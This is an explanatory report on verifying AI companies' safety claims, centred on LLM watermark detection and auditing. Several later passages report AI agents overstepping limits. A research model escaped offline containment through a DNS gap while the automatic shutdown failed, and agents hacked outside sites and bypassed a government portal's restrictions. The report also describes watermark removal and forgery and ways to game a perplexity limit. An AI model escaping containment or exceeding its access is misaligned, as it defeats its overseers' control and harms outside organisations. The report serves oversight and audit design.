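It also wouldn't show how well the company's detector works. Testers deliberately give the model near-even choices between words, but in an essay the model has little choice about many of the words. Outsiders can't see the detector's threshold either. They can, however, learn something about the watermark's design. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the strength of the tilt, the number of tokens the watermark reads and the length of a key list, the last to within 11% of the true value. An outsider could then build a similar watermark on an open model and measure how detectable it is, but that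 wouldn't reveal how often the company's detector flags human writing.

Privacy claims, such as Anthropic's that its mark can't identify a user, are even harder to verify. A black-box test can check for one crude form of tracking, a separate key for each account. The tester would run the fruit test from two accounts and compare the tilts. If they differed, that would suggest separate keys, although the company might just have changed its key between the tests. If they matched, the two accounts probably shared a key, but the watermark could still carry a second signal that appears only in other contexts.

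### Watermarks that no outside test can find

Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that a watermark can be designed to defeat every test of this kind. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one with a realistic amount of computing. This must hold even if the tester chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier answers and has the unmarked model for comparison.

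An unbiased watermark doesn't have to meet this standard, because a company's key stays the same and a tester can bring up the same context again and again. The tests above depend on that repetition. Christ and colleagues prevent it by making sure that practically no context ever seeds the watermark twice. Their software does the following:

1. It turns each token into a string of bits. GPT-4 had 100,277 tokens, so each one needs 17 bits.
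2. It writes the beginning of the answer with ordinary random numbers and keeps a running total of how surprising the text is. A bit that had probability p adds −log₂ p.
3. When the total reaches a set threshold, it stores the whole answer so far as a seed.
4. For each later bit, it uses the key, the seed and the bit's position to compute a number u between 0 and 1. It writes 1 if u is no higher than the model's probability for 1, and otherwise it writes 0.

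If the threshold is 128, any given opening that reaches it had a probability of at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, so no tester will see the same one twice. The numbers therefore look freshly random in every answer. In the fruit test, the answer would end before the watermark begins, because an even choice among four fruits adds only 2 to the total. Longer answers wouldn't help, since each would have its own opening and its own seed.

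The company's detector doesn't know where the seed ends, so it tries every possible opening and checks whether the rest of the text follows the key. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography. Aaronson credits the three researchers with substantially improving his scheme.

Making a watermark undetectable has drawbacks. Christ and colleagues show that any undetectable watermark must leave highly predictable answers unmarked. In 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues considered the Christ scheme not yet practical, mainly because it was slow. They tried a simpler version, a Gumbel watermark that switches on only after sufficiently unpredictable text. This made the watermark harder to detect from outside, but detection with the key also became less reliable. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*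 (Wang and Shang, 2025) still presents separate practical and theoretical designs, and only the theoretical one has a formal guarantee of undetectability.

A negative result is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of watermark than others. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company has a watermark. If the test would detect it 56% of the time and raises false alarms 5% of the time, a negative result lowers that probability to about 32%. If the watermark is undetectable, the probability stays at 50% no matter how many prompts the tester sends.

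The published versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain both base each choice of token on the key and the preceding tokens, so repeated prompts should be able to expose them. If a well-controlled test of Gemini, Claude or European ChatGPT found nothing, the company would need to explain why. The same result would not count against a company that claimed to use an undetectable watermark, because the test would find nothing whether or not the claim was true.

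## Proposals for detectors that outsiders can use or audit

If a company keeps its detector private, outsiders have to trust its results. The company sets the threshold and decides who may submit texts. It also settles disputes, so someone wrongly flagged can challenge the finding only through the company's own tool (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Publishing the detector with its key would let anyone check a text, but would also make the watermark easier to remove or forge.

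### How much a public detector helps attackers

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in experiments at Meta. They tried to remove watermarks from an open model's answers and to forge them on human-written answers, first without a detector and then with detectors that revealed different amounts of information.

Paraphrasing alone, without access to a detector, removed a two-key Gumbel watermark from 82% of the answers. Access to a detector that answered only yes or no raised this to 93%, and access to one that gave a score for every token raised it to nearly 100%.

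Forgery depended much more on the detector. Attackers succeeded at most about 1% of the time when they had no detector or one that answered only yes or no. When the detector gave them a score for each token, they succeeded up to 79% of the time, depending on the watermark and the attack. A detector that gives only a single overall score carries a similar risk, although exploiting it takes more queries.

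The risk of forgery depends more on how much detail a detector gives in its answers than on whether it is public. Keeping the detector secret also doesn't stop forgers from learning a watermark from thousands of watermarked responses.

### Approved users, public services and regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI currently let approved organizations send texts to their detectors. Researchers can measure a detector's error rates this way, but nobody outside the company can confirm an individual result. The company also sees every text submitted, which may deter a newspaper from checking an unpublished document.

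A public yes-or-no service would also let an accused student run the test. Milis and colleagues suggest protecting such a service by limiting queries, or by answering at random when a score is close to the threshold. Both measures would hinder honest users. With a limit of 20 checks a day, an auditor would need 150 days to submit 3,000 texts. With random answers, a borderline essay could get a yes one day and a no the next. Auditors would need separate access without these restrictions.

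Alternatively, the company could give its key to a regulator or an independent auditor, who would run the detector without the company's help. *ChainMark* (2026) proposes a watermark designed for this, with a detector that needs the key but not the model. The regulator chooses a maximum false positive rate, a minimum text length and the share of tokens to mark, and a formula turns these into settings for the company. The formula assumes more regularity than real text has, so someone must recalibrate the detector on a sample of ordinary writing before using it.

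An auditor trusted with the key could also inspect how the company assigns its keys. But each additional holder of the key could leak it. Nemecek and colleagues note that auditors already inspect key management in other security-critical fields, but no accredited body does so for watermarks.

### One public key and one private key

Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the watermark. Their design builds on TextSeal, Meta's version of the Gumbel method, which already alternates between two keys. It works as follows:

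1. For each token, the software picks one of the two keys at random, with equal chances, and uses it to choose the token.
2. The company publishes a detector for one key, which anyone can use.
3. The company keeps the other key secret. Its private detector combines the scores under both keys to decide whether a text is marked.
4. The private detector then compares the two scores, which should be about equal in an untouched text. If a text counts as marked but its public score is much higher than its private score, someone has probably forged the mark. If a text counts as unmarked but its public score is much lower, someone has probably removed it.

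For example, an unmarked text of 200 tokens scores about 200 under either key, with a standard deviation of 14.1. If a marked text of the same length scores 280 under each key, the public detector, which uses only one key, measures an excess of 80, or 5.7 standard deviations. The private detector adds the two scores and gets 560 instead of 400. The standard deviation of the sum is 20, so the excess of 160 is 8 standard deviations, which makes the private detector more sensitive.

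If a forger edits a human text until its public score reaches 280, the private score stays near 200 because the forger doesn't have the private key. The total of 480 is 4 standard deviations too high, so the text counts as marked. But the two scores differ by 80, which is also 4 standard deviations, and this gap reveals the forgery. In practice, the detector estimates how large a gap to expect by chance. It does this by randomly swapping the two keys' scores at individual tokens, 50,000 times.

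The researchers tested the design at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Text | Public key alone | Both keys |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers, about 360 tokens on average | 91.0% detected | 98.3% detected |
| First 100 tokens only | 24.6% detected | 57.7% detected |

Comparing scores wrongly flagged 0.17% of untouched watermarked texts as forged. Detection took 44 milliseconds per text, and the comparison took another 277. These results are for one model from the Qwen family. With a small Gemma model at a temperature of 1, detection with the public key alone caught only 1.6% of 100-token passages.

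The comparison doesn't detect ordinary paraphrasing, which weakens both scores equally. When attackers with access to token scores took the comparison into account, up to 45% of their forgeries still passed both tests. A company that adopts this design should therefore publish only yes-or-no answers.

The design also makes victims of forgery depend on the company. If the public detector flags a forged text, only someone with both keys can run the test that might expose the forgery. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the private detector to regulators, social media platforms and plagiarism services. They also made the design work with SynthID-Text, so Google and Anthropic could adopt it without switching to the Gumbel method.

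### Watermarks with a true public key

Aaronson had wanted a scheme in which inserting the watermark requires a private key but checking it requires only a public one. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presents such a scheme, which embeds a digital signature in the text. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, so publishing the detector doesn't let others create new signatures.

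The signature needs a lot of text, about 1,000 tokens according to Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *VOW*. They detected 97.4% of marked texts of that length. Their small test model solved 55% of a standard set of programming problems without a watermark and none with this one. Although they were testing a rival to their own scheme, such a large drop suggests that the signature works badly when a model has little choice of words.

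Editing is another problem, because the detector needs an unbroken stretch of text to recover the signature. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes how to build a public image watermark that survives edits. It requires a summary of the image that stays almost the same after harmless edits and that an attacker can't match with a different image. Milis and colleagues describe the result as possible in principle but intractable in practice.

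*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the company sign a short number and publish it in a register, which avoids embedding a whole signature in the text. The watermark favors words that agree with that number according to a public rule, and anyone can test whether a text agrees with a registered number. Because the evidence is spread over many words, some words can change without destroying the mark. In tests on 30 texts of 2,000 tokens, the detector accepted 97% to 100% of them after various edits and none of 90 control texts.

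Fu and colleagues acknowledge that finding zero false positives is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3.3%. The result is also hard to reconcile with the published rule. Unmarked text should match any given number on about half of the points checked, so a threshold of 50% agreement should have accepted about half of the ordinary unmarked texts as marked. A looser threshold of 30%, which they also tried, should have accepted nearly all of them. The prototype rejected every one at both thresholds, so something other than the published rule probably produced the result.

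The prototype also uses a placeholder for the public-key check, so the most important part of the design doesn't exist yet. The published procedure gives each answer its own registered number, tied to the prompt, so a company that promises its watermark can't identify a conversation would have trouble using that procedure.

### Proving that a private detector gave the right answer

A company could also keep its detector private and prove that each answer is correct. Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing a secret number used in it. For a green-list watermark, the steps are:

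1. The company publishes a fingerprint of its key. Nobody can work out the key from the fingerprint, and the company can't later substitute a different key that matches it.
2. Someone submits a text, and the company uses the key to count the green tokens.
3. The company's software produces a proof that a key with the published fingerprint gives exactly this count for this text.
4. Anyone can check the proof, calculate the score from the count and compare it with the threshold.

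This would help in Filan's example, in which police ask OpenAI whether its model wrote a letter. OpenAI could refuse to answer, but it could not deceive the police with a false "no" by running the detector with the wrong key.

For a text of 200 tokens, producing a proof took about 16 seconds with a green-list watermark and 32 seconds with SynthID-Text. For 2,000 tokens, it took about 30 seconds with the green-list watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. Checking a proof took less than two seconds, and the proofs for 200-token green-list texts were between 1 and 14 kilobytes. At 32 seconds each, one server could prove the results for 3,000 SynthID-Text passages of 200 tokens in a little over a day.

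Duan and colleagues had to replace the functions that generate the watermark's random numbers, because proofs involving the usual ones are slow to generate. A company would have to make the same change before marking its text. Anyone who checks the proof must also see the text. The proof also reveals the count, the kind of overall score that helps attackers, so a company might not want to issue proofs to everyone who asks.

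Luan and colleagues keep the text secret from the company as well:

1. The company publishes a signed record that contains a public key, the exact detection rule and a description of the outputs it promises to mark.
2. The auditor divides the text into overlapping runs of three tokens, scrambles each one and sends them to the company.
3. The company applies its secret key to the scrambled runs and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key in the record.
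4. The auditor unscrambles the results, which show which tokens are green, and counts them.

The auditor can check a text for a watermark without showing the text to the company or seeing the company's key. The auditor can save the exchange with the company and show it to a court, which can repeat the check without the company's help.

With a false positive target of 1 in 100,000, the detector wrongly flagged 6 of a million unmarked texts and caught 99.4% of marked 200-token texts. Checking 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds, not counting network delays. But the watermark is a strong, biased green-list watermark, and it reduced the model's correct answers from 81% to 78% on a set of math problems and from 55% to 50% on programming problems.

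The auditor also learns the result for every token, and forgery was easiest in Meta's experiments with that level of detail. Luan and colleagues show that someone with this access can construct text that passes the test even though the model didn't write it. Their method therefore suits trusted organizations better than the general public.

### A blind audit that doesn't need the key

An auditor can measure a detector's error rates without new cryptography or a published key. Wang and colleagues, whose black-box detection method relies on a watermark switch, outline a process overseen by a regulator. The company supplies marked and unmarked text while keeping its key secret, and a certified auditor tests the text and reports the results.

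The same division of work would suit a blind test of the company's own detector:

1. The auditor decides in advance which text lengths, languages, subjects and kinds of editing to test.
2. The auditor generates marked texts through ordinary customer accounts, using products that the company says it marks.
3. The auditor collects unmarked texts from AI models, ideally including the same model with its watermark off, and human texts from before the watermark existed.
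4. The auditor removes anything that reveals where a text came from, mixes all the texts and submits them in random order.
5. The company returns its results without knowing which text is which.
6. The auditor publishes the share of marked texts that the detector caught and the share of each unmarked group that it wrongly flagged.

Outsiders can use the unmarked AI texts to check whether the company's detector is looking for a watermark or just for AI style. A style detector would flag many of these texts, but a watermark detector should flag them no more often than it flags human writing.

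Suppose the detector flags none of 3,000 unmarked texts. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of texts. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an auditor would therefore need about 300,000 texts without a single false alarm. A few false alarms raise the bound:

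| False alarms in 3,000 unmarked texts | Measured rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

These bounds apply only to the kinds of text tested. If people wrote half of the 3,000 texts and AI models wrote the other half, a test with no false alarms gives a bound of 0.2% for each group. A bound of 0.1% for people writing in a second language would require 3,000 of their texts. The texts should come from many writers, because essays by the same student may share phrases that cause the same false alarm.

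An auditor needs fewer texts to measure the detection rate. If the detector catches 800 of 1,000 marked texts, the rate is 80%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. A low rate can be ambiguous, though. If a company claims 95% and the auditor measures 48%, the detector may be weak, or half of the texts may have had no watermark. Scores would help distinguish these cases, because if half of the texts had no watermark, about half would score like human writing and the rest would score high. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release detectors that report scores. A company could show the scores only to auditors to limit the risk of forgery.

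They also want companies to release matched outputs, with the watermark on and off, so that outsiders can check its effect on quality. They demonstrated this by running the published SynthID-Text code on two open models, generating answers with the watermark, without it, and without it again using different random numbers. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers did. On programming problems, the share of correct answers was 3.1 percentage points lower with the watermark on one model and 0.4 points higher on the other, where the difference could easily be chance. They think a company would need only a configuration flag to produce the same outputs from its own model.

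The experiment also shows why tests of published code can't replace an audit. At a false positive rate of 1%, the team's detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages, whereas the SynthID-Text detector in Meta's October comparison caught 89% at a lower false positive rate. The two teams used different models and settings, and Google and Anthropic have not published the settings they use. Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies could safely disclose their settings, because successful removal attacks don't depend on them.

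### Is the audited system the one in production?

A company could pass an audit with one system and serve its customers with another. Cryptographic proofs don't prevent this. They show that the company used the registered key to check a text, but not that its chatbot used the key to write one. According to Luan and colleagues, checking whether a company watermarks what it promised to typically requires sampling its outputs.

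| Design | Who can check a text | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access for approved organizations | Those organizations | That the company reports each result honestly |
| Limited public service | Everyone | That the company reports each result honestly |
| Key held by a regulator or auditor | The key holder | That the key holder is honest and the company uses this key for its products |
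| One public and one private key | Everyone with the public key; the company and its partners with both | The company's findings on forgery, and that it marks what it promised |
| True public key | Everyone | That the company marks what it promised |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone who receives the text and the proof | That the company marks what it promised |
| Detection on scrambled text | Auditors with access | That the company marks what it promised |
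| Blind audit | Nobody; it measures error rates | That the company treats other users' texts the same way |

The best check combines a blind audit with proofs. The auditor would buy ordinary subscriptions under names the company can't link to the audit, generate texts at irregular times, and have the company check them for the watermark and prove the results. If the check finds the watermark using the registered key, the product used that key for those texts.

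The proofs also close a loophole in the blind audit. A company with no watermark could save everything its model writes, look up each submitted text, and appear to have a detector with a high detection rate and almost no false alarms. It could not produce a valid proof this way, because the result has to follow from the registered key.

Even this combination can't confirm that a watermark is anonymous, because the company could add a second signal under a key it never registered. Only an inspection of how the company generates text and manages its keys could rule that out.

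The auditor would also have to repeat the test, since a company can change its software afterward. A monthly check of 100 texts per product would be enough to notice if marking stopped. If the detector catches 95% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, the number flagged would fall from about 95 to about 1.

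## How watermarking compares with other safety commitments

Before ChatGPT existed, people were already asking which promises by AI companies outsiders could check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) studied how far developers make "verifiable claims" about their systems and how well other parties can assess them. Such a claim could turn out to be false, and evidence can make it more or less likely to be true. "Our detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human essays" is a verifiable claim, but "our model is safe" is too vague to be one.

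Brundage and colleagues looked for evidence in institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as logs that show who did what) and hardware (such as measurements of computing power). They call a developer trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence for its claims. They add that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that laws and their enforcement matter greatly.

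A promise about future conduct is harder to check than a claim about a finished system, because a test in October says little about November. Five questions help to sort such promises:

- Is the promise precise?
- Does it leave evidence outside the company?
- Who can test it?
- Could the company pass the test without keeping the promise?
- What follows a breach?

### Safety frameworks and system cards

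In a safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities that its models might develop and says what it will do if they appear. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a company publishes with a model. Anyone can see whether these documents exist, but it is much harder to tell whether they are accurate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, shows how other safety commitments differ from watermarking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two ways a model's hacking ability can reach "Critical", a level above "High". One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

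OpenAI's definition of the Critical level is far more specific than "dangerous", but it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model meets the definition. On August 7, 2026, it wrote that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming Astra model.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also no Elite challenges. This is a large jump in ability, but it doesn't settle whether the model meets the first definition of Critical, because careful readers could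 disagree about what counts as "many" and "hardened".

A low risk rating is easier to disprove than to confirm. If a company says a model can't break into a hardened network, one successful break-in refutes the claim, but a hundred failures might only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. A Critical rating is more believable than a low one because it obliges the company to add safeguards, but there is still some reason to doubt it, since a frightening rating can also be good advertising.

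The company can also change the framework, which it can't do with the EU's marking rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, and that most of the existing version dated from 2023. There are good reasons to update a document written when many of the dangers were theoretical. But a company that loosens a threshold after a model crosses it can comply with the new version despite breaking its original commitment. Outsiders can spot this by comparing versions, as they can with Anthropic's statements about watermarks.

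OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". A safety case would give critics more to work with than a one-word rating, because they could attack each step of the argument, but only if the company shows it to them.

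### What an outside test can confirm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published a much stronger test of OpenAI's Critical rating on December 1, 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results were:

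| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate on this network were below 78%. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models. The results are mainly relevant to the second definition of Critical, which covers attacking hardened targets when given a general goal.

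The test covered only one network, without active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also ran it with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. AISI confirmed that the models are dangerous without safeguards, but checking whether OpenAI's safeguards work would take another set of runs with them switched on.

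OpenAI promised in August to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test Astra. AISI's report is good evidence that it did. But OpenAI did not say which organizations would test the model, how long they would have, or whether they could publish what they found. A company could satisfy that wording by choosing friendly testers, giving them too little time, or handing over a weaker version than the one it sells.

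AISI had the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from November 10 to 13. That was enough time for only two consecutive 42.6-hour runs, so a tester who couldn't run several at once would have learned little about a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra. The public saw the results about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

Readers also could not compare OpenAI with its rivals, because AISI's report on the results, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), covers only OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other labs' models.

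The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, shows how much weaker a general promise of testing can be. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signers and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the agreement was too weak. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. A company that never let anyone test a model could say that testing wasn't appropriate, and outsiders couldn't observe anything that would prove it wrong.

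The call has some value because it commits the signers to a public position, and critics can ask them why a particular model went untested. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) labels the text a "diplomatic statement", and the text has no enforcement procedure that a tester could use. A checkable version might read: "Before each launch, we will give AISI the final model for ten working days, with safeguards on and off, and AISI may publish its results." Anyone could then ask AISI whether it had received the model.

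### A pause and a stop button inside the company

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of its restricted training environment. The model was supposed to be offline, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

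OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It announced no end date but said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to break the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

The scope of OpenAI's training pause was fairly clear, but outsiders could inspect almost no evidence of it. ChatGPT users would probably have noticed nothing. OpenAI's staff knew whether training had stopped, and its suppliers may have seen some signs, but outside researchers had to rely on the company's statements.

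A lab's claim that it doesn't need to pause training is as hard to check as a claim that it has paused, because the two cases look much the same from outside. In August, after OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause.

Outsiders can learn about failed containment, but not about a model that misbehaved and stayed contained. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, in July, so people outside OpenAI had evidence of the attack. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI tried to break into a US Education Department website, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. TechSpot notes that Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. For the escape on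 September 20, the public relied on OpenAI's own incident report.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing in that report that its own automatic shutdown had failed. But self-reporting can be slow. OpenAI's agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September.

OpenAI has since described a better way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* presents a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output is supposed to stop even if the system itself breaks down. OpenAI's November 18 post lists this among its wider safeguards. Training now takes place offline, and monitoring automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表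 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The promised 35 seconds are counted from when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job, not from when the model misbehaves. In the September escape, a working 35-second halt triggered by the person who acknowledged the alert would have ended the run after at most about 18 minutes and 35 seconds, instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of that shorter time would still have been spent noticing the problem, which the promise doesn't cover.

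An auditor could test the halt with unannounced drills:

1. The auditor gets a list of running jobs from a source that doesn't depend on Control Room, such as the records of the computing clusters.
2. The auditor picks jobs at random and gives the order to stop them.
3. Independent equipment records when each job produces its last output.
4. The auditor publishes the times, including any job that Control Room couldn't find.

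If all 60 jobs stopped in time, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such jobs would fail to stop. The independent list is essential because a company could pass every drill on the jobs connected to Control Room while a risky job ran elsewhere.

OpenAI's monitoring raises the same problem of coverage. The company said in August that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company didn't say what share of its total computing that work makes up. If the system covers half, it adds 10% to the total cost, and if it covers a twentieth, it adds 1%. Outsiders therefore can't work out from the 20% figure how much of its work OpenAI monitors. A company that says "We watermark our text" without listing the models and products covered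 leaves the same gap.

### A limit on how capable models may become

In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

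Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text. The model reads the text one token at a time, and each time the tester notes the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity that a model could not go below without proof of safeguards.

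A number like this looks much easier to verify than "Critical". To make their numbers comparable, companies would have to use the same text, which none of their models had seen in training. They would also have to convert the results to a common unit, such as uncertainty per character, because their models split text into tokens differently.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

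The objection about gaming is sound. A company trying to stay under a limit on ability would want a high perplexity, which makes a model look less capable, and it is easy to raise. Before reporting each probability, the company's software could average it with a uniform guess over a 100,000-token vocabulary. This would roughly halve the probabilities in the example and raise the perplexity from 4 to about 8. The model would be just as capable, and the company could undo the change with simple arithmetic.

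An auditor could catch this trick. After "The ball rolls down the", the altered software would give "hill" a probability of only about 50%, even though "hill" almost always follows. Across many texts, tokens given a 50% probability would appear far more than half the time. Other tricks would be harder to catch. A company could leave the kinds of text used in the test out of the training data, which would raise the model's perplexity on the test without much harm to its programming ability. Or it could submit a weaker model and withhold its best one.

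Even if companies are honest, a limit on perplexity may not prevent dangerous capabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text, so it can make the model much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. Companies near the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make their models more dangerous without changing the measured perplexity.

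According to Axios, all the frontier AI companies had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier by August, so they are willing to cooperate to some extent. But Altman and Brockman's plan is still a proposal, and the companies can't breach it until they agree on the limits and on a test.

### The promises side by side

The table separates the publication of a safety document from its accuracy, and the pause from the halt system, because the answers differ.

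| Promise | Is it precise? | Evidence outside the company | Who can test it | How a company could pass without keeping it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark text under the EU rule | Partly; no minimum detection rate | In the text, but normally readable only with the key | Approved detector users and regulators | Mark only what testers are likely to check | Possible EU fines |
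| Publish a framework or system card | Yes | The document | Everyone | Publish one with little in it | Criticism; possible fines in California |
| Rate a model's dangers accurately | Partly | The model's behavior, if testers have access | Testers with access | Test too weakly to find the danger | Criticism; possible fines in California |
| Allow testing "where appropriate" (Paris Call) | No | Reports, if testers may publish | Nobody can test the wording itself | Call testing inappropriate | No set penalty |
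| Pause training | Partly | Almost none | OpenAI, or an inspector with access | Continue training out of sight | No set penalty |
| Halt output within 35 seconds | Yes, once someone decides to stop | None | OpenAI, or an auditor running drills | Leave risky jobs off the system | No set penalty |
| Stay within a perplexity limit | Not yet | Little, especially for unreleased models | The companies, or an auditor with access | Alter the probabilities or submit a weaker model | Undecided |

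California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework or makes certain false statements about catastrophic risk. In a case about the framework, a state lawyer would have to prove that its wording prohibited what the company did.

A precise commitment can still be impossible for outsiders to check. OpenAI's 35 seconds is the most exact figure in the table, yet an outsider has no way to time a single halt. Watermarks are easier to check, even though the EU rule is vague about how well they must work, because every sufficiently long marked text contains evidence and an approved researcher can collect as many texts as the budget allows.

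Counting published system cards is the easiest test and an objective one, which helps explain why the scorecards for the White House pledges relied on documents. But it answers the least interesting question, which is whether a company published a card. By contrast, AISI spent five months preparing to check a single important statement in such a document.

### Is watermarking an easy case?

Watermarking is in several ways easier for outsiders to check than other safety commitments. Anyone can buy thousands of ChatGPT answers to test, but outsiders can't pay to inspect OpenAI's training clusters. The test is harmless, so researchers don't need a sealed laboratory or a model with its safeguards removed. They can also use theory to predict how often a watermark detector should raise a false alarm, whereas AISI has no comparable theory for predicting how often it will overlook a dangerous ability.

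Companies also have less to gain from cheating on watermarks. Dropping a watermark might save some computing and keep a few customers. Secretly training through a pause could put a company weeks ahead of its rivals, and hiding a model's ability could let the company avoid a limit that its rivals follow. Inspectors should therefore expect companies to try harder to deceive them about pauses and capability limits than about watermarks.

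The opposite view is that watermarking is unusually hard to verify because the evidence is secret by design, and sharing the means to detect it can weaken the watermark. Most other safety promises don't have this conflict. For example, OpenAI could let an auditor time its emergency stop every week without making it less effective.

Watermark checks also differ from AISI's test in who holds the secret. The company being checked has the watermark key, whereas the examiner held the secret in AISI's test because the models had not seen the network before. That is much better for the examiner, and a blind audit of a watermark detector partly copies it by hiding from the company which texts carry the mark. But once companies know a test well, they can train their models for it, so AISI has to keep building new ones.

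Outsiders can't check a watermark without its secret key, but it becomes one of the easier safety commitments to verify if a trustworthy auditor gets access to the detector and enough texts. Access alone helps much less with a pause or a capability limit, because the auditor would also have to establish that the company has no second cluster or stronger model elsewhere. Successful watermark audits would therefore be weak evidence that outsiders could verify a pause. But if companies won't let outsiders measure the error rates of a watermark that a law requires, there is little reason to expect them to open their training clusters voluntarily.

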